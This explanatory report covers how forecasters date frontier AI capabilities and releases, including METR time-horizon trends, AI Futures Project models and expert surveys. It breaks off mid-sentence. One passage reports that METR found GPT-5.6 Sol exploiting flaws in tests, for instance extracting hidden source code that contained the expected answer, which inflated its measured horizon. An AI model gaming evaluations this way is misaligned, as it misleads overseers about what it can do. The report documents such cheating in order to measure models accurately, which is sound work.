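# Forecasting when frontier AI capabilities and models will arrive while the deciding plans are hidden

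## What is being dated and which decisions are hidden

People who forecast AI progress predict dates for two kinds of event. A capability milestone is the first time an AI system can do a specified task, such as a programming job that takes a skilled person a week, whether or not the public can see it. A release is the day a developer makes a model available to outsiders, either a chosen few or anyone who signs up. Most forecasters are outsiders. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ("frontier") models and decide in private what to train, when to stop and what to let others use. A decision that affects the date is hidden if the forecaster cannot observe it or if nobody has made it yet.

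### From computing power to access

Every date for a model comes from the same sequence of steps. The developer first divides its computing power among new training runs, paying customers and its own staff. It then trains the model, usually in the two stages described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with GPT-4. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text, and the developer then adjusts it using human judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Staff find out what the model can do and test it for dangers. Management then decides whether to release it as a public product, offer a trial to selected partners, or keep it inside the company.

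The steps overlap more than this order suggests. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites Anthropic's statement that it provisionally used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. He also points out that a developer's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use upstream of release, because companies that use their best systems to speed up research shape which later systems appear, and when.

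One model therefore has several dates. OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the same month it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model. It ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released GPT-4 on 14 March, about seven months after training ended. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the release, and adds in a footnote that some of the safety work began earlier.

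When the capability arrived is harder to determine. OpenAI kept improving the model after August, so "finished training" most likely refers to the first stage. That stage seems to have been enough for exam questions. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. Scores on individual exams changed considerably in both directions (a school mathematics contest rose from 20% to 32%, and microeconomics fell from 90% to 76.7%). OpenAI also found free-response answers hard to compare fairly, because its method of collecting them favours a model that follows instructions.

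Other abilities probably came later. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, but it had access only to earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that the final version had a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and, in some cases, better problem-solving. So a milestone defined by exam scores probably dates to August 2022, while outsiders can't tell in which month between then and March 2023 the model reached one defined by long practical tasks.

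### Secrets and mysteries

A forecaster who lacks the developer's plan may be in any of four situations, and they call for different work.

The plan may exist and be hidden. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report what share of their running computation goes to internally deployed models, and how far those models differ from the public ones. They concede the commercial objection that such figures could tip off rivals to a new training run well before release. (Their term "internally deployed" covers any model that staff use for sensitive work such as AI research, including models the public can also use. An internal model in the sense that matters for release dates is narrower: it exists and staff use it, but the developer has not released it.)

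The deciding plan may also not exist yet. OpenAI writes that it had been revising its deployment plan for GPT-4 since early August 2022. It also recruited forecasters with proven records to predict how changes in the launch, including its timing, would affect the risk of a race among developers. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI still launched in March 2023. Someone with access to all of OpenAI's files in August 2022 would probably have found drafts and options but no settled launch date.

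A developer can also change a settled plan because a test goes badly or a rival moves first. In the holds of 2026, for example, developers delayed or cancelled releases and paused training. A leaked launch date can therefore be accurate when it leaks and wrong a month later.

The remaining possibility is that a developer announces a plan it doesn't intend to carry out, or denies a plan it has. In 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked a question about GPT-5. Its background note mentioned rumours that OpenAI had started work on the model, and that the company's chief executive had denied this. Nothing in the note suggests that the denial was false, but forecasters had to decide how much weight to give it.

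Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's formal estimates, told a US commission that a secret is something one can steal, like the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. There is no point in stealing a mystery, because the people one would steal it from don't know the answer either. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, drew the same distinction but preferred the word "puzzle" for a secret. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* (2007), he wrote that a puzzle has an answer even when nobody can find it, whereas the answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors. An analyst can only frame a mystery,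 by identifying the critical factors.

A plan that has been made but hidden is a secret, while a plan that has not been made yet is a mystery. If a hidden plan may change, its current content is a secret and whether it will survive is a mystery. If nobody means to carry out an announced plan, the real intention is a secret and the announcement is misleading. Treverton gives the example of Iraq, where US intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle and got the answer wrong. He suggests that thinking about Saddam's motives might have led analysts to ask whether fear of his neighbours could make him boast of weapons he did not have.

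Most links in the chain from computing power to access contain some of each.

| Step | Secret (the answer exists) | Mystery (nobody has decided) |
|---|---|---|
| Allotting computing power | The present split; training runs under way | How the developer will divide next year's capacity |
| Training | The size and start of the run | When to stop, if no end is fixed |
| Measuring capabilities | Scores that staff have recorded | Which further abilities to train for |
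| Safety testing | Findings so far | What to do about findings still to come |
| Release decision | A date already set | A date not yet set; whether a set date will hold |
| Form of access | Terms agreed with partners | Whether limited access will widen |

An unfinished model's future capabilities fit neither column well, because no decision settles them. The developer still has an advantage in forecasting them. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a coding test by extrapolating from models that used at most a thousandth as much computing power, so it had a private capability forecast.

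The distinction affects where a forecaster should spend effort. More facts about a training run help with the secrets but do little to predict a release decision that management has not yet made. For such questions, Nye recommended a wide range of open sources. He also warned about mixing the two. He said one could estimate from Iran's own facilities that it would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon, but smuggled material and expertise from the collapsing Soviet Union could make that estimate wrong. The ten-year estimate was a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated assumption is true. A date for an AI model that assumes no deliberate delay is also conditional.

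### What a dated forecast contains

A single date is a poor summary of this uncertainty. A proper forecast gives, for every date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date when that probability reaches 50%, and an interval, such as from the 25% date to the 75% date, shows the spread. Forecasters can also build these probabilities from hazard rates, the chance that the event happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet.

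In July 2025, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of GPT-5's release at 24% before August, 75% before September, 85% before October and 92% before the end of the year. August therefore held 51 percentage points, and if they were spread evenly over the month, the median was about 16 August. On Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, the crowd's recorded median for *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) was 12 August 2025, with the middle half of its probability between 3 August and 3 September. That interval extends more than twice as far after the median as before it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

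The Metaculus crowd also put 5.5% on dates after 1 January 2026, which covers both "much later" and "never". A model may never be released even when the capability exists. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public deployment. One participant thought developers would train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper, smaller models distilled from its outputs. Twenty responses are too few to establish a rate, but they are reason enough not to assume that every capability will be released.

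A chance that a release never happens makes its median date later. Suppose a forecaster puts that chance at 20%. The overall probability of release reaches 50% only when the probability assuming it happens at all reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). A median that assumes the release will happen is therefore earlier than the overall median, and the two are easy to confuse. If the chance of "never" is above 50%, there is no overall median date.

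GPT-5's release date fell inside the Metaculus interval, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities were good. Calibration has to be tested over many forecasts. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen, and about half of all outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 50% intervals.

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The final crowd forecast on the RAND platform gave GPT-5 a 2% chance of public release in 2023. It did not come out that year, so the score is (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. If OpenAI had released it that year, the score would have been (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

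If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. They can't change the second term, which differs between secrets and mysteries. With a secret, the developer has made a firm decision, and someone who learns it can state a probability near 0 or 1 and expect a score near zero. With a mystery, the decision is still open. If it is evenly balanced, q is 0.5, and nobody inside or outside the company can expect a score better than 0.25.

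### When a release counts as a release

Forecasts are scored using resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether an event occurred and on what day. For GPT-5, these rules differed widely. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, GPT-5 counted only once anyone could use it, free or through a paid subscription. A Manifold question about whether GPT-5's arrival would make traders expect human-level AI sooner had looser criteria. It defined a launch as a formal unveiling, with a presentation or at least a paper on test results, and access for the public or "at least journalists/privileged outsiders".

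Suppose OpenAI had shown the model on stage on 1 May, lent it to reviewers that day, and opened it to subscribers on 1 August. The date would be 1 May under Manifold's rule and 1 August under RAND's. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's schedule exactly could still be three months off by misreading the question. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, used a rule that falls between these two. According to a copy of the rule on the data site Struct, an open beta or an open rolling waitlist counted, but a closed beta or other private access did not. If OpenAI had started an open rolling waitlist on 1 June, Polymarket's date would have been 1 June, but RAND's condition that anyone can have access would probably still not have been met.

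A marketing decision that nobody had yet made could also have changed a question's answer without any change in the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he was not sure the expected model would be called GPT-5. Under the Manifold question on broad release, a model with another name would count only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting. RAND's rule depended on whether the model was a true successor to GPT-4 or only an update.

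The wording made no difference to the date. Metaculus's separate question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) resolved to 7 August 2025, the same day as the one on public availability. The crowd's date for the announcement was 14 August, two days after its median for availability. A model can hardly be on general sale before its maker announces it, so the odd order must come from different forecasters or from forecasts recorded at different times. Definitions matter more when access is staged. Polymarket's 2026 wording for GPT-5.6, also copied by Struct, still excludes closed betas and private access, so a model that OpenAI gave only to selected partners would not count as released.

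## Extrapolating capability trends to a date

To predict when AI will reach a capability milestone, forecasters usually measure how fast AI systems have improved on some scale and extend the trend to the level the milestone requires. One influential scale is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

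### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite (version 1.1) has 228 self-contained, automatically scorable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

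Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, which METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, writes in this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and found a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

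A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The AI typically finishes several times faster, and it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire, and probably less for someone who knows the code.

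### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait for any target is:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present level)

This extrapolation uses 16 hours as the present level because METR warns that its current suite can't measure longer horizons reliably. The target is 167 hours, about a working month. That is 10.4 times the present level, or 3.4 doublings.

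The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster fits. METR (2026), in its January post on version 1.1 of the suite, gives 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, uses a round figure of four months.

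| Trend | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| Round figure | 4 months | 14 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months |

METR added its 16-hour warning when it put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April 2026, on the chart. If the frontier was at 16 hours that day, it would reach a working month in February 2027 on the fastest trend and around the end of January 2028 on the slowest.

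An error in the current horizon estimate affects the forecast date less than the choice of trend does. METR says its choice of tasks often leaves a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size moves the date by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months, while switching from the fastest trend to the slowest moves it by a year. The difference between trends also grows with the distance to the target. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, which would take 20 months on the fastest trend and 45 months on the slowest.

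Estimates of the doubling time within a given period are fairly consistent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Poleg's *Old/New* gives later values of 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, close to METR's January figures. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used an unrelated benchmark, with a language model estimating how long people would need, and found a doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026.

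Choosing which period to use is harder. The recent trend reflects current training methods, but it rests on fewer models and depends more on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new suite and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. The revision alone moves the projected working-month date more than two months earlier.

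The time scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Difficulty for AIs barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and followed a nearly straight line elsewhere. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, so trends that start in 2023 probably include some easy doublings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. If he is right, whether progress looks exponential depends as much on the chosen scale as on the AIs.

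### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

A time horizon of one working month is an arbitrary target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to predict when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Nobody knows what time horizon that requires, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates a measure more closely related to the milestone, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at such companies.

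The simple version of the method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2x now, a speed-up of 20x at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. The method subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1x means no help. The resulting quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

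He had little firm evidence for the current speed-up. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4x, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

The growth rate also came from Anthropic's surveys. Reported speed-up went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (speed-up − 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual capability trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

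Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

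The estimate of the current speed-up matters most here, because 1.2x and 4x differ by a factor of fifteen once 1 is subtracted. The method no longer depends on an unclear target, but its starting point is unclear. If employees always exaggerate (speed-up − 1) by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected but the starting point is too high. The surveys also may not be comparable, since the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean.

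### The fuller model

The group's full simulation, the AI Futures Model, lets the growth rate change. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better software. It shows this to users as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and better software adds the rest.

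At each capability level, the simulation combines human programmers and AI agents into a total supply of coding labour. The doubling time of (speed-up − 1) shortens as AIs take over more tasks. Effective compute grows faster as AI automates research, and its growth also depends on how quickly companies add hardware and staff. The user enters the current speed-up and doubling time, and the simulation calculates when AIs can do all the coding. In the median case, this happens at a speed-up of 32x. The authors think the true figure is a little lower, so the simple version uses 20x.

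The authors also use revenue to estimate that point. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so they extend that relationship and guess how much a leading developer would earn on reaching Automated Coder. They assume revenue will grow five to seven times a year instead of ten because they expect a slowdown. The method leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much computing power a developer devotes to paying customers.

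The time-horizon version needs a target length, which is its weakest input. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change moves the forecast six months earlier. Eli Lifland's requirement in the original model was about 125 years, which takes seven more doublings than Kokotajlo's one year and so adds 28 months.

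Each author combines the three methods, giving the most weight to coding speed-up. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views.

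### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

With targets this distant, it matters whether doublings get quicker. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before. Then n doublings take D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) months, and even infinitely many take only D ÷ (1 − r). These are the waits from 16 hours if the first doubling takes four months:

| Target horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
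|---|---|---|
| Working month | 14 months | 12 months |
| Working year | 28 months | 21 months |
| 125 working years | 56 months | 31 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The AI Futures Project argued that an AI that eventually beats humans at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to reach infinity in finite time. A commenter with a background in physics disagreed. He wrote that a software engineer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago, but their ratings are still finite and still rising.

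Kokotajlo replied with a simple picture where an AI starts a task ahead of a person but improves more slowly than the person with extra time. The horizon is the point at which the person catches up. Once the AI also improves faster, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. The reader answered that returns to extra time diminish and eventually hit a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the conclusion was the same with curved performance lines instead of straight ones. Another reader pointed out that humans can do things in minutes that field mice couldn't do in any amount of time.

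The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential with a lower target was a reasonable view, and the simulation has a setting for it. Past data don't show whether the trend will accelerate. METR found that an exponential fitted the results for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but an acceleration that begins later would barely show in those results. This is one reason to use coding speed-up, whose target is only four or five doublings away, so the shape of the curve matters less.

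### Where the measurements break down

METR is running out of hard tasks. Version 1.1 of its task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already considered the suite nearly saturated.

Small changes to the data or the fit can then change the measured horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 had done better and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its measured horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because its few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and there are no very long tasks to constrain the other end. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter.

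Cheating can change the result far more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Depending on the rule, the model was anywhere from almost four doublings short of a horizon of one working month to already past it.

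According to Newsroom America, METR extended its tests in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

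A time horizon therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at a four-month doubling time. Redwood did not think the gap on internal tasks was growing rapidly, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found in OpenAI's own data that the company's horizon on real internal tasks, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's trend will give dates that are too early for anything that depends on ordinary research work.

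### Decisions built into the trend

METR publishes a measurement only once a model is public, so its trend plots models by release date. Each date therefore includes a hidden release lag, the time between a model reaching a capability inside the developer and its release. If the lag is constant, the trend's slope is right, but each date is later than when the developer had the capability. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before releasing it. A changing lag distorts the slope as well. If the lag grows by three months over two years, progress that took 24 months appears to take 27, and a true doubling time of 89 days looks like 100.

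The chart also omits some models. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, and *How to game the METR plot* contends that METR mainly adds models it expects to advance the frontier. A model that a developer never releases may not appear either. If developers started keeping their best models to themselves, the public trend would flatten while progress inside the companies continued.

Including a company's internal models can change the estimated trend, as a METR investigation of Anthropic shows. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used an index that Anthropic builds from several tests, and included models that the company had not released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards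 Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models rule out explaining the trend as a single jump at Mythos with otherwise no change of pace, which could have been a reading of the public models alone.

A milestone 30 ECI points away would take two years to reach at 15 points a year, but under 13 months at 1.9 times that rate. Anthropic's index is not the ECI, so only the ratio applies here. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because METR's published report has redactions.

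Capability trends also reflect developers' past choices about spending and training. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML, which has a set-up that recent training had not focused on, though it had little early data for comparison. Anyone who extends the recent trend assumes that developers will keep increasing their spending at a similar rate and targeting the same skills. The AI Futures Model can relax the first assumption because it projects computing power separately, but its dates still depend on companies moving as fast as is technically feasible.

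### Checking AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI progress, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of actual progress for each quantitative prediction, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Their overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65%, or 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. They raised the overall estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

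The scenario has coding fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by the actual pace of progress, as a fraction of the scenario's pace, gives the adjusted wait in months. At 75%, the wait is 28 months, which moves the date to August 2027. The date is December 2027 at 65% and March 2027 at 90%.

That calculation treats all the graded measures as equally good guides to the milestone. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that developers' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The speed-up score is also low partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up that existed when the scenario began. Even so, speed-up is the measure closest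 to Automated Coder, so a good score on data centres doesn't make up for a poor score on speed-up.

In November the same measure gave the opposite result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's Anthropic report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster, an acceleration reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The earlier grades and the new figure can both be right, because the grades mostly covered the level that various measures had reached, whereas the new figure is a rate at one company.

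The group then dated a later milestone, an AI researcher so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027. The group also kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May moved the dates later. The February date rests on futures that were very unlikely in the simulation and were selected to match a single uncertain estimate. METR itself would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

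## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

In trend extrapolation, a few people choose the inputs. The organisers of an expert panel instead ask hundreds or thousands of people for probabilities and combine the answers into a date. Members may rely on trends, inside knowledge or instinct, so the date depends on who answers. It also depends on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

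### From a question to a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the longest series of such surveys. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes how their answers were turned into dates. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at three fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The aggregate median date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

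Averaging forecasters' probabilities for each year gives a different result from averaging their median dates. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2040, while another gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. Their average probability for 2040 is 50%, so the group's median is 2040, although the midpoint of their medians is 2066. A forecaster who is confident in an early date can therefore make the group's median much earlier.

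The format of the question also affects forecasts. For the survey's broadest milestone, machines outperforming humans at every task, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away (about 2040). Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away (about 2057). The survey's published median of 2047 combines the two groups. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022.

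### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts calls this milestone high-level machine intelligence, and defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks researchers about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. However, the dates researchers gave for the two milestones were decades apart.

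| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

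Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. That probably made the hardest cases more vivid. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Disruption would have to be very likely and very damaging to account for the 69-year gap by itself, so the sequence of questions or the word "occupation" probably explains much of it.

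The dates given for two descriptions of nearly the same event differ by 69 years, so neither is reliable to within a decade or two. Changes over time in the answers to one question are more informative, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical. The date for all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. By 2023, AI Impacts had widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

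These samples probably include few of the people most likely to know developers' private plans. The 2024 survey had a 10% response rate and analysed 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio, its organisers think it underweights researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Other sampling errors look smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the lead researcher reports that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023 and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so their under-representation makes the published date slightly too late.

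### The missing condition

The instruction about scientific activity makes 2047 a conditional forecast, and respondents had to decide for themselves which events would break the condition. A world war that closed laboratories clearly would. One company's decision to hold back a model probably wouldn't, and it is unclear whether a government ban on large training runs would.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of major disruption before 2047, and thinks disruption would cut the chance of reaching the milestone by then from 50% to 25%. The overall chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%, so the forecaster's unconditional median is later than 2047. It gets later still as disruption becomes more likely or more damaging.

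Grace and colleagues state the condition in their abstract. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) omits it when giving the 2047 date in its summary. It also describes the occupation date as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Portfolio also gives 2042 with no condition. Such conditions predate the AI Impacts series. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) records that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 conference for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and the median answer was 2050.

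For 39 narrower tasks, such as building a payment processing site, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to do the task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year "if they chose to". The resulting dates estimate when each task will become feasible, so a forecast could be right even if a developer gave the task low priority and completed it years later or never.

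### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in past forecasting competitions. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

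The demanding definition of AGI required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the year if that happened. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Given arrival before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives an approximate overall forecast:

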